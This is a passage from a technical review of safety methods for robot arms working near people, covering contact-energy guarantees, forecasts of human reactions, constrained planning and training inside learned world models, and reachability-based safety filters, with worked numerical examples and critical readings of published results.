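where v and m are the speeds and masses of the robot and the hand, and e describes how strongly they rebound. The planned motion always ends at a standstill. If the planner can't find a new safe motion, the robot finishes the previous one and remains stopped.

Li and colleagues prove that this keeps the person safe with a chosen probability over the whole operation, which is stronger than a guarantee for each step. The proof assumes that the person's motion is a smooth, deterministic function of the two positions and that a stopped robot can't hurt anyone. The value of β it prescribes was too cautious for the tasks, so the experiments used β = 2. The proven probability therefore does not apply to the experimental results.

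In a simulation with 15 kinds of human behaviour, including people who approached or avoided the robot, the planner reached its goal in significantly fewer steps than a version that had to avoid all contact. Neither version caused an unsafe collision. The team then had a real robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto a volunteer's arm. When the gripper had to stay within 8 cm of the arm, the planner finished in 29.3 seconds and the contact-avoiding version took 223.5 seconds. Only one person took part, so the difference may not be typical. A plausible explanation is that the task required the gripper to stay close to the arm, but the contact-avoiding version was too uncertain about the arm to do so until it had collected more data.

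Whether a collision counts as gentle depends on the limit. The formula gives the momentum exchanged in the collision, not the peak force. The dressing test used a limit of 1. With the masses from the handover and no rebound, that would permit a speed of 1.75 m/s against a free hand, compared with 1.35 m/s under the transient force limit. An engineer would have to derive the limit from the force tables before the guarantee could replace power and force limiting.

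### People react to the robot

Forecasts that use only a person's past positions, such as those of Thumm and colleagues, do not change with the robot's plan. A world model could in principle predict that a worker will wait if the arm approaches quickly and reach for the part if it stops. No published test seems to have measured how well world models predict such responses to a robot arm, though one may exist.

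A model that learns these responses from recordings may predict them wrongly for motions the robot never made. Suppose a factory records 1,000 approaches in which the arm always slowed to 0.25 m/s, and the worker stepped aside in 900 of them. A model trained on these recordings may predict that people step aside. If the planner then considers a faster approach at 1.0 m/s to save time, the rollout shows the worker stepping aside, and the motion passes the check. But the recordings contain no fast approaches, and workers may have stepped aside only because the slow arm gave them time.

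Testing the model on more recordings from the same factory wouldn't reveal the error, because the arm was slow in those too. A margin calibrated on them would be unreliable for the same reason. The new planner also changes how people behave, so recordings that were accurate when they were made can become misleading. In the puzzle study by Pereira and colleagues, one participant reported watching which way the arm moved and then taking pieces from the other side.

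The method of Li and colleagues reduces the problem. They collected the first data, 16 examples in the dressing test, while the robot stood still, so the model began with no evidence about how people react to a moving robot. The model's uncertainty grows as the robot moves away from the positions in the data, so the planner started cautiously and became more confident as new data arrived. However, the model uses the robot's position but not its speed, so it predicts the same step whether the arm arrives quickly or slowly. A large neural world model may not become less confident outside its data unless its developers build that in.

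A more direct approach is to estimate whether the person has noticed the robot at all. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, model a person's choice of action u as a compromise between reaching a goal and staying safe:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \eta_1\, Q_{\text{goal}}(u) + c\,\eta_2\, Q_{\text{safety}}(u)$$

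Q_goal is high when the person is far from the goal, Q_safety is high when the person is close to the robot, and the two η values are weights. The danger awareness c is 1 for someone who takes the robot into account and 0 for someone who hasn't seen it or ignores it. The robot can't observe c, so it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value.

Suppose the robot at the bench initially assigns a 50% probability to the worker being aware of it. In each time step, an aware worker has a 60% chance of slowing down, and an unaware one has a 10% chance. If the worker slows, the probability of awareness rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. If the worker instead keeps walking at the same speed for two steps, the probability falls to 16%, and the arm should plan for someone who won't give way.

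Merely watching the person can take too long, so the robot also gives a warning signal when the risk of collision starts to restrict its plan. The signal may alert the person, and the robot infers from their response whether it did. In a simulation with a self-driving car and 1,000 pedestrians, the signal reduced slowdowns by about 90% and full stops by about 70%. Half the pedestrians were aware from the start, a quarter became aware when warned, and a quarter never reacted.

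The large reductions depend on those shares, which the team chose. The simulated pedestrians also followed the same kind of decision rule that the car used to predict them, so the test leaves out the error that matters most in practice, which is that real people may not follow that kind of rule. The car had to keep the estimated probability of coming too close to a pedestrian below 10% at each predicted step, and that limit is far too high for a workplace.

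According to the paper's appendix on game theory, someone who expects the robot to give way has no reason to change course, and so behaves exactly like someone who hasn't seen it. Workers at the bench who have learned that the arm always stops may therefore look unaware of it, and the arm will stop for them even more often. If a later version of the software is trained on these workers, it may learn that people never step aside, a safe assumption that would slow the robot down.

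### Using a forecast without depending on it

A limit on human speed doesn't depend on what the person thinks of the robot. If the limit is high enough, the reachable set computed from it remains valid for people who are distracted, startled or overconfident. The worst case is therefore the better basis for the final check before the arm moves, while the forecast can help the planner choose among motions.

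The gain from this arrangement is limited, though. Even if the forecast correctly predicts that the worker will halt at the bench, the final check still assumes 1.6 m/s and stops the arm at a gap of 1.26 m. The forecast can help the arm avoid some stops by slowing down early or taking another path, but it can't let the arm work any closer to the worker. The arm can work closer only if the forecast replaces the assumed speed in the check, as in the system of Thumm and colleagues. The guarantee then becomes a probability that applies only to people who behave like those in the calibration data.

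In the method of Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, the robot avoids positions that the person will occupy with at least a chosen probability. At a threshold of zero, it has to avoid the entire reachable set. A higher threshold shrinks the region the robot must avoid and lets it move faster, but excludes unlikely movements, which would include a stumble.

Beckert and colleagues' two-level idea suggests a better compromise for the handover. The worst case could determine when the arm must be slow enough for harmless contact, and the forecast when it must stop. For a worker speed of 1.6 m/s, the arm would have to start slowing at a gap of 1.16 m to reach 0.15 m/s in time. It could then keep approaching as long as the forecast predicted no contact. If the worker reached out suddenly and the forecast had not predicted it, the worker's hand would meet an arm moving at 0.15 m/s. That speed is within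 the clamping limit only if the hand is still, so the bench would also need enough free space for a moving hand to recoil. None of these groups tested this exact combination, but SARA shield already has a version that permits low-energy contact. Thumm and colleagues did not use that version with their forecasts.

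## Planning and training under constraints inside a world model

A rollout predicts the gap between arm and worker, and a formula turns that gap into a pass or a fail. A planner can use the result to choose a motion just before the arm moves. Developers can also use it to train a policy in advance or to change what a finished policy does. If the world model's predictions are the only check on safety, errors in them affect all three methods.

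### A planner that checks the rule

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues use one of the simplest planners. Like the planners described earlier, it samples action sequences, executes the start of the best one and plans again, but it scores only one random batch each time it plans. A planner for the handover would also check the separation rule on every rollout. It would search better if it refitted the sampler to draw each new batch close to the best sequences so far.

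```
at every control step:
    z = encode(latest observations)
    sampler = broad distribution over action sequences
    best = none
    repeat 4 times:
        draw 200 sequences of 10 actions from the sampler
        for each sequence:
            roll it out in the world model, starting from z
            score  = sum of the predicted task rewards
            margin = smallest (predicted gap - required gap)
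        passing = all sequences with margin >= 0
        if passing is empty:
            refit the sampler to the 20 largest margins
        else:
            refit the sampler to the 20 best scores in passing
            best = best-scoring sequence that has passed so far
    if best exists: execute its first action
    else: brake
```

If no sequence passes at first, the search moves towards larger gaps until one does. With these settings the world model makes 8,000 one-step predictions before each action, so the method suits small latent models better than video generators.

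The planner guarantees only that the chosen sequence passes the check in the model. The required gap should therefore include a calibrated margin for prediction error, although the search can still favour sequences whose gaps the model overestimates. The check also covers only the rollout, so a sequence of ten 0.1-second steps can pass and still leave the arm in a position from which every later motion fails.

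### Hard limits, penalties and multipliers

The loop above treats the rule as a hard constraint, so no amount of task reward can make up for a violation. The arm therefore brakes whenever no motion passes, even if the best one fails by a millimetre. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes predictive controllers with either hard or soft constraints. A soft constraint permits a violation but subtracts a penalty from the score.

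Suppose the planner at the bench has three candidate motions, and the penalty is a fixed weight for each centimetre the gap falls short.

| Motion | Task score | Shortfall | Total, weight 0.1 | Total, weight 0.4 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path at full speed | 10 | 15 cm | **8.5** | 4 | −5 |
| Straight path, slowing late | 8 | 5 cm | 7.5 | **6** | 3 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 cm | 5 | 5 | **5** |

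Only the largest of these weights makes the planner obey the rule, and whether it is large enough depends on the scale of the task scores. If a developer later doubles all the task scores, the totals for a weight of 1 become 5, 11 and 10, and the planner goes back to slowing late.

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the software adjusts itself. The usual goal, as Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) write it in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, is to maximise the expected reward J_r while the expected total cost J_c of an episode stays within a budget d. The method combines the two in one expression and updates the multiplier λ from the observed costs:

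$$J_r-\lambda\,(J_c-d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. The step size α sets how fast.

In the example, suppose the budget is 2 cm, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0.1. The first handover runs at full speed and falls short by 15 cm, so the multiplier rises by 0.13 to 0.23. The arm now slows late, and each shortfall of 5 cm adds 0.03 to the multiplier. Above 0.6, the arm takes the detour instead, and each detour lowers the multiplier by 0.02. From then on, the multiplier hovers around 0.6, and the arm slows late in two handovers out of five. The average shortfall is 2 cm, which meets the budget exactly, but 40% of the handovers break the separation rule by 5 cm.

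### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on the average cost can also allow a rare, severe violation. Suppose the cost of a handover is the number of newtons by which the contact force exceeds 140 N, the clamping limit for a hand, and the budget is an average of 1 N. An arm meets this budget if it presses with 141 N in each of 100 handovers, but also if it stays below 140 N in 99 of them and presses with 240 N in the other one. Cutting the budget to 0.1 N still allows one contact of 240 N in every 1,000 handovers.

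Simsir and colleagues put an upper cap on their version of the multiplier. They prove that as long as the multiplier never hits the cap, the average of the costs fed to it can exceed the budget only by an amount that shrinks with more updates. They add that this doesn't guarantee that any particular policy or episode will stay within the budget.

Engineers can constrain the bad cases directly. Zhang and colleagues mention limits on chance or risk to reduce rare but damaging force spikes. A chance limit caps the probability of exceeding 140 N. A risk limit might cap the average cost of the worst 1% of handovers, which is 1 N for the first arm above and 100 N for the second. Both need good predictions of rare events, which are the hardest to learn because the training data contain few examples.

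### Rules learned from people's judgements

Some rules, such as a ban on motions that startle people, have no agreed number to check against. Kazantzidis and colleagues learn what counts as safe from people who watch clips generated by a world model. They tested this on a simulated racing car that should stay off the grass. They first trained the world model on 600 recorded drives, some of which included mistakes. A person then drove inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, deliberately making errors that did no harm there.

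For each pair of short clips from those drives, the person says whether each clip is safe. Only if both are safe does the person also say which one is better. The answer becomes a label between 0 and 1. If only the first clip is safe, the label is 1. If both are safe and the first is better, it is 0.75. A reward model r̂ then learns to reproduce the labels through

$$P(\text{first clip preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

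where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. To produce 0.75, the first sum has to be larger by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference produces exactly 1, so training keeps pushing safe and unsafe clips further apart. The planner described earlier then maximises r̂.

The car slowed for bends and almost never touched the grass, although it covered less track than a version trained on plain preferences with ties allowed. The 500 answers took about 66 minutes, compared with 62 for that version. With a second person's answers, the car stayed off the grass completely in ten trials. A conventional agent that learned by trial and error directly on the track covered more track but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

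The learned rule is still a penalty, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a theorem that safety takes priority, but its proof shows only that safety answers influence the reward model more strongly during training, and it puts no limit on violations. When they added potholes to the track and gave them slightly more weight than grass, the car hit almost none but drove on the grass more often to avoid them. The method also broke down once more than about 15% of the safety-critical answers were wrong. Two people who judged the same clips disagreed on only about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both answered, but both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, in some cases because the world model had generated nonsensical things.

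Nobody has tested this on a robot arm. Workers at the bench could watch clips of the arm's predicted approaches and reject those that feel threatening, but the clips can't include a hazard that the world model fails to predict.

### Training a policy inside the world model

Planning at every step takes time, so developers often move the work into training. *SafeDreamer* (2023), an early example, first trains a world model on recordings from a random policy that include a safety cost at every step. The policy then acts in latent rollouts. One network learns to estimate future reward and another future cost, and the system updates the policy together with a Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the system runs an episode in its environment, using either the policy or a planner, and adds the recording to the data.

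*SafeDreamer* therefore learns about costs partly by incurring them, which rules out training it from scratch next to people. Its multiplier is meant to keep the average cost acceptable, and the costs in its rollouts are only as accurate as the learned estimate.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action policy, meaning one that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. No new runs in the environment are necessary while the policy trains. The team first collected 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, and used them to adapt a video generator into a world model. Training then repeats these steps:

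1. The policy proposes 16 trajectories from the same starting image, in blocks of eight movements, and the world model predicts the resulting video.
2. One network scores each predicted frame for task success. Another estimates the probability of contact at each movement.
3. The software averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in each trajectory to get its cost.
4. It compares each trajectory with the other 15 and makes the better ones more likely, where "better" means

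$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}-\eta\,\frac{c-\text{mean}(c)}{\text{sd}(c)}$$

Here r is the task score of a trajectory, c is its cost and η is the multiplier. The budget for the average cost is 0.2.

Averaging only the highest probabilities stops a long harmless motion from diluting a collision, but short contacts still fit within the budget. If the model assigns a contact probability of 1 to three movements and 0 to the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. The comparison within the group also fails when all 16 trajectories have the same cost. The second term is then zero for each, so the policy learns nothing about safety from a group in which all trajectories collide equally.

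The main test used 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate with an obstacle nearby. At level I, the obstacle is close to the target object. At level II, which the policies never saw in training, the obstacle is further from the object but in the arm's path. A safe success is a completed task with no collision. The collision figures below are averages of the published results for the individual tasks.

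| Method | Treatment of safety | Task success, level I | Safe success, level I | Runs with a collision, level I | Safe success, level II | Runs with a collision, level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Copies collision-free demonstrations | 52% | 39% | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| AEGIS | Filters each action | 32% | 29% | 19% | 31% | 12% |
| PPO | None | 54% | 40% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| SafeVLA | Cost budget, no world model | 54% | 45% | 29% | 50% | 24% |
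| WMPO | World model, no budget | 61% | 45% | 36% | 46% | 32% |
| WoVR | World model, no budget | 51% | 38% | 41% | 44% | 26% |
| *SafeDojo* | World model and cost budget | 65% | 53% | 27% | 50% | 26% |

*SafeDojo* has the best safe-success rate at level I, mostly because it completes more tasks. It collides about as often as SafeVLA, which has no world model, and at level II it collides at least as often as WoVR, which has no safety budget. AEGIS has far fewer collisions than any other method but also completes the fewest tasks. For a robot that works near people, a collision in more than a quarter of runs would be unacceptable regardless of its success rate.

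The differences were larger on a real Franka arm with a box in its path. In 50 trials, ten for each of five tasks, the policy from *SafeDojo* completed 38 and touched the box in three of those. WoVR completed 33 but touched the box in 22 of them, and SafeVLA completed 20 and touched it in two. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and had no people in the workspace. The training labels record only whether contact happened, so the policy can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

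There is little evidence that an adjustable multiplier beats a fixed weight. In a comparison on one task, the adjustable version succeeded safely 48% of the time and the fixed one 46%, but the fixed one completed the task more often overall (68% compared with 60%). The multiplier's starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to move far from a bad starting value, so in practice someone still had to choose the weight.

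The contact estimate also depends only partly on prediction. Within each block, the network uses the planned movements and the latent state from before the block begins, but not the predicted frames. Adding predictions from inside the block raised safe success from 48% to 50% and lowered task success from 60% to 58%. Using those predictions alone gave 36%. The latent states for later blocks come from the rollout, so prediction errors can still build up.

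Compliance here means that the average cost predicted by the model stays within the budget. At the chosen point in training, that average was 0.101, about half the budget. Yet on the task used for these comparisons, the final policy hit the obstacle in 28% of its simulated runs. Predicted cost and collision rate measure different things, and the team states that meeting the budget doesn't establish compliance in deployment.

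### Training on contact force in a physics simulator

A handover often requires contact, so a binary contact label is too crude for it. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used the contact force to train a small UR3e arm to pick objects from a person's open palm. The training used a physics simulator with hand-written equations rather than a learned world model. Such a simulator computes a force at every contact, which video models don't.

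The reward includes 500 points for reaching the object and a safety term that simplifies to 50 − F, where F is the force on the hand in newtons. The final version doubles the safety term and adds terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand. The penalty per newton is fixed and does not change at the 50 N threshold. Counting only the reaching reward and the doubled safety term, a contact below 300 N would still earn a positive total. The policy learned to be gentle because gentler contacts earn more, but hard contacts remained possible.

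In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. The full reward reduced this to 0.2%, although the count given elsewhere in the paper, one violation in 1,000 runs, would be 0.1%. The policy trained with the full reward succeeded in 87% of runs. A method with a Lagrange multiplier had the same 0.2% violation rate but succeeded in only 56% of runs, so a well-tuned fixed penalty did better here.

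Mulkana and colleagues then ran 360 real handovers with 12 people and five objects. Forces stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them, far under the 140 N clamping limit for a hand. No other method in this section has measurements from a robot working with people.

These results are not a guarantee, however. Random variation in the actions could make the policy unsafe in simulation, so the team added a shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. With the assumed mass of 0.93 kg, that permits speeds up to 0.80 m/s. The team argues that this keeps the force below 50 N, but with the hand stiffness in the 2016 specification, a trapped hand that absorbs 0.30 J would experience 212 N. The shield therefore guarantees only a limit on energy, and the low forces probably result more from the policy's gentle approach than from the shield. The participants may have helped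 too, since they were told to be cautious and sometimes adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. In a separate test, half of the arm's reaches ended more than 1 cm from the target.

### Changing what a finished policy does

Retraining a large policy for every new rule takes a lot of computation. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) change the probabilities that an existing policy assigns to its actions, without retraining it. Their policies steer a simulated household robot by choosing from a short list of actions, such as moving forward 20 cm or turning by 30 degrees.

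The method needs a backup policy whose only purpose is to satisfy a rule in signal temporal logic. For each action on the list, the software predicts what happens if the robot takes that action and then follows the backup policy until the rule's time limit. If the whole predicted trajectory has positive robustness, the action passes. The software removes the actions that fail and rescales the rest:

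$$\pi^{*}(a)=\frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{passing}}\pi(b)}$$

Suppose the policy gives "forward" a probability of 60%, "left" 30% and "right" 10%, and "forward" fails. The new probabilities are 75% for "left" and 25% for "right". This distribution is the closest to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all those that give failing actions zero probability.

The derivation also includes a Lagrange multiplier λ, which in effect scales the probability of each failing action by e^(−λ) before the rescaling. With λ = 2, the robot would still choose "forward" about 17% of the time. As λ grows without limit, that share falls to zero and the penalty becomes a hard constraint.

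The filter can enforce rules with deadlines if it looks ahead to the end of the time limit, but not if it checks only the next state. Suppose the arm in the handover is moving at 0.5 m/s when a stop signal arrives. Ignoring the reaction time, it needs 0.2 seconds to stop and has 0.4 seconds to do so. The filter would let it continue for 0.2 seconds and then remove every action except braking.

In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. Yüksel and Aksaray combined three policies with two backup policies and ran each combination 200 times.

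| Policy | Found the laptop, no filter | Found the laptop, with filter | Obeyed the rule, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 59% or 71.5% | 100% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 85% or 97.5% | 100% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 95.5% or 99% | 100% |

The two figures in the middle column are for the two backup policies. Without the filter, no run satisfied the rule, but the policies had no information about it, so the useful comparison is how much the filter reduces task success. Task success fell most for SPOC, which was trained only by imitating demonstrations. Such policies tend to perform poorly in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, and the filter may push them into those situations.

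The perfect compliance follows from a proof that the robot will satisfy the rule if the backup policy can satisfy it from the start and the predictions match the real motion exactly. The simulation met the second condition because the software had the robot's equations of motion and a map of a house in which nothing moved. With a learned world model and a worker walking towards the bench, neither condition would be certain to hold. If no action passes, the software switches to the backup policy, but a wrong prediction may already have let the arm come so close to the worker that no policy can stop it in time.

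## Safety filters learned from a world model

A safety filter tests each action a policy proposes and replaces those that fail. If the test checks only the present state, the filter often acts too late. Suppose the tool in the handover moves at 1.0 m/s towards a hand that rests on the bench 20 cm away. Nothing has touched the hand yet, but the tool will travel 30 cm before the arm can react and stop, so it will hit the hand unless the arm can swerve.

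Spills work the same way. If a robot yanks an open bag upwards by its closed end, the contents may stay inside for a moment, but no later movement can stop them from spilling. A useful filter has to recognise such states and intervene before the robot reaches them.

### States from which failure is certain

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding these states. It starts from a margin function l, which is negative when the system has failed and positive otherwise. For a collision, the margin could be the distance to the obstacle. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever reach from there if it acts as well as possible, or, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes it,

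$$V(s)=\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l\big(s_t\big)$$

where π is the policy and s_t is the state that it reaches at time t. If V is negative, every policy leads to failure. If V is positive, at least one policy avoids it.

Software doesn't have to try every policy, because the value of a state follows from its own margin and the values of the states that can come next. When a few variables describe the system, software can compute V on a grid. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10¹⁴ for the seven joint angles of a typical research arm. The latent state of a world model can contain hundreds of numbers or more, so a neural network has to learn an approximation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this equation:

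$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,l(z)+\gamma\,\min\Big(l(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big)$$

z′ is the latent state the world model predicts after action a, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The discount γ is slightly below 1 so that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Suppose an arm carrying an open tray of screws jerks it upwards. Suppose also that each of the first two states in the table leads to the next whatever the arm does, and that the third is permanent.

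| State | Margin l | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray tilting fast, screws still inside | 0.4 | −0.191 | 0.112 |
| Screws sliding over the rim | 0.1 | −0.197 | −0.080 |
| Screws on the worker's hands | −0.2 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

The calculation runs backwards from the failure. With γ = 0.99, the value of the second state is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.197, and the value of the first is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (−0.197) = −0.191. The first state has a comfortable margin of 0.4, but its value is negative because the spill is already unavoidable. With γ = 0.6, the present margin gets too much weight, so the first state wrongly looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore set γ to 0.9999.

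If the arm could still level the tray from the first state and reach a lasting state with a value of 0.3, the first state's value would rise to about 0.30. The equation always assumes the best available action, so a state counts as lost only if no sequence of actions from it can avoid failure.

### Building the filter

Nakamura and colleagues call their method Latent Safety Filters. Their main hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles, and the robot had to avoid spilling any. They built the filter in five steps:

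1. They recorded 1,300 runs with the bag. In 1,000 of these the arm made random movements, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings. A pretrained image network called DINOv2 turns the views from two cameras into a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the last three states and actions.
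3. They trained a failure classifier, which provides the margin l. One of the team marked the frame in each recording where a failure began, which took about 2.5 hours for all of them. The classifier learned to give positive numbers for safe frames and negative numbers for failures.
4. They learned the value function and a safety policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The rollouts started from recorded observations, so this step caused no further spills.
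5. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The threshold is above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays. The filter ran 15 times a second. It needs only one prediction per proposed action, compared with 8,000 for the planner in the previous section, because the search takes place during training and the value function stores the result.

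Training pushes the classifier's margin above a small positive number for safe frames and below the corresponding negative number for failures. The sign gives the predicted class, but the size doesn't measure a distance, so a frame with a margin of 0.4 isn't necessarily twice as safe as one with a margin of 0.2.

Switching abruptly to the safety policy can spoil the task. A smoother filter would change the proposed action only as much as necessary, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) shows that existing latent value functions are unsuitable for this, partly because of the margin and partly because they learn from the safety policy's actions. Their estimates are therefore poor for the task policy's actions, which are the ones the filter has to judge.

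### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

The first test of Latent Safety Filters used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. The system has only three variables, so the team could compare the learned filter with an exact solution on a grid. The filter classified about 98% of states correctly. It misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting points where the car could avoid the obstacle, the filter's safety policy did so 240 times, while a policy that received the car's true position did so 246 times.

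In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, which was harder to write as a distance rule. In one recorded failure, the classifier's margin became negative only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

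The team then ran the task from 50 starting positions. They compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that learns the probability of a future failure and overrides the policy when the estimate exceeds a limit.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy, trained with a penalty for failures | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
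| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented some failures without stalling the robot, but blocks still fell in one run in five. It improved on the unfiltered policy by eight runs out of 50, and chance could explain part of that difference.

In the Skittles test, a person steered the real arm by remote control. Without the filter, the operator could grab the closed end of the bag, pull up sharply and spill the contents. With the filter on, the safety policy overrode the pull and the sweets stayed in the bag. When the operator swung the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the movement but allowed it. When the operator held the bag by its open end, the filter did not intervene. This part of the test was a demonstration without a trial count.

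The team tested the filter on policies that had learned to lift the bag from human demonstrations. They deliberately trained one policy badly, using demonstrations in which a bag that was sealed inside was lifted by its closed end. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a drop of 64%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often lost around 85%. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did little harm to a policy that already rarely spilled.

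The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. With one of them, it began to override the movement before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model had never learned how they move. Such a filter might handle a worker's hand in an unfamiliar glove, but a part that looks familiar and weighs twice as much as usual is probably more dangerous.

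### When the world model predicts an escape

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too confident. In one version of the car test, the recordings contained no right turns. The filter then treated states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car, an error that is inconvenient but safe.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a dangerous gap in a world model's training data. A simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training recordings never showed it entering the rectangle. When a rollout steered the car into the rectangle, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere else, in a safe place. Without data on what happens inside the rectangle, the world model produced a familiar scene.

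Like a planner, the value function uses the action with the best predicted result, even if that prediction is wrong. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that some action in the second state of the tray example puts the screws back in the tray, with a lasting value of 0.3. The second state's value rises from −0.197 to 0.10, and so does the first state's. Because of this single impossible prediction, a filter with a threshold of zero would now let the arm continue.

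The error can also affect hazards that do appear in the data. Seo and colleagues trained a safety filter for a car on 50 random drives and 1,000 careful ones, in which the car always stayed far enough from the obstacle to avoid it. The original type of filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe. From 181 difficult starting points, its safety policy kept the car safe only 63% of the time.

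### Treating disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues propose a remedy called UNISafe, which makes the robot avoid situations that the world model's training data cover poorly. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere.

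Some events are unpredictable even with unlimited data, and a filter that avoided all of them would hardly let the robot move. The measure of disagreement, u, therefore subtracts the randomness that each network expects:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(f_k)$$

Each f_k is the probability distribution predicted by one of the K networks, and H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For example, two networks' predictions of a single quantity might differ by 4 units. If each network predicts random variation with a standard deviation of 1 unit, u is about 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each predicts a standard deviation of 4 units, u is only 0.12, because noise could account for the difference.

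Any predicted step with a disagreement above a threshold ε then counts as a second kind of failure. The new margin is

$$\tilde l=\min\big(l(z),\;\kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\big)$$

where κ is a positive scale factor. Suppose the impossible rescue of the screws has a disagreement of 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and κ is 1. The rescue now has a margin of −0.4, which is worse than the spill, so it no longer counts as an escape. The values of the first two states return to −0.191 and −0.197, and the filter stops the arm from jerking the tray in the first place.

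With the careful drives, UNISafe classified only 5% of the unsafe states as safe and kept the car safe for 82% of the difficult starting points. The team also ran 1,000 simulations of an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
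| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same filter, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but it overrode the policy five times as often. The version in the last row failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although the paper says UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. But that version left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished, so separating out noise helps mainly by letting the robot finish more runs.

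On a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe again led to fewer collapses than the original filter when the team replayed 50 sequences that had brought down the tower. If disagreement exceeds the threshold even for the safety policy's action, the robot halts and waits for a person. In the demonstrations, changing the colour of one block didn't trigger a halt, but a scene very different from the training images did.

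The threshold ε comes from conformal calibration on recordings similar to the training data. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how often it fails to detect unfamiliar ones, because the calibration recordings contain none.

### Networks that agree on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate such a miss in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned from the slower car, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the value function is consistent with its training target. It failed too, because both depended on the same wrong model.

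At every step, their alternative measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest value. If the predicted state has a value of 0.35 but the lowest value within the radius is 0.10, the filter uses 0.10. That is below the threshold of 0.2 used in the hardware test, so the safety policy would take over.

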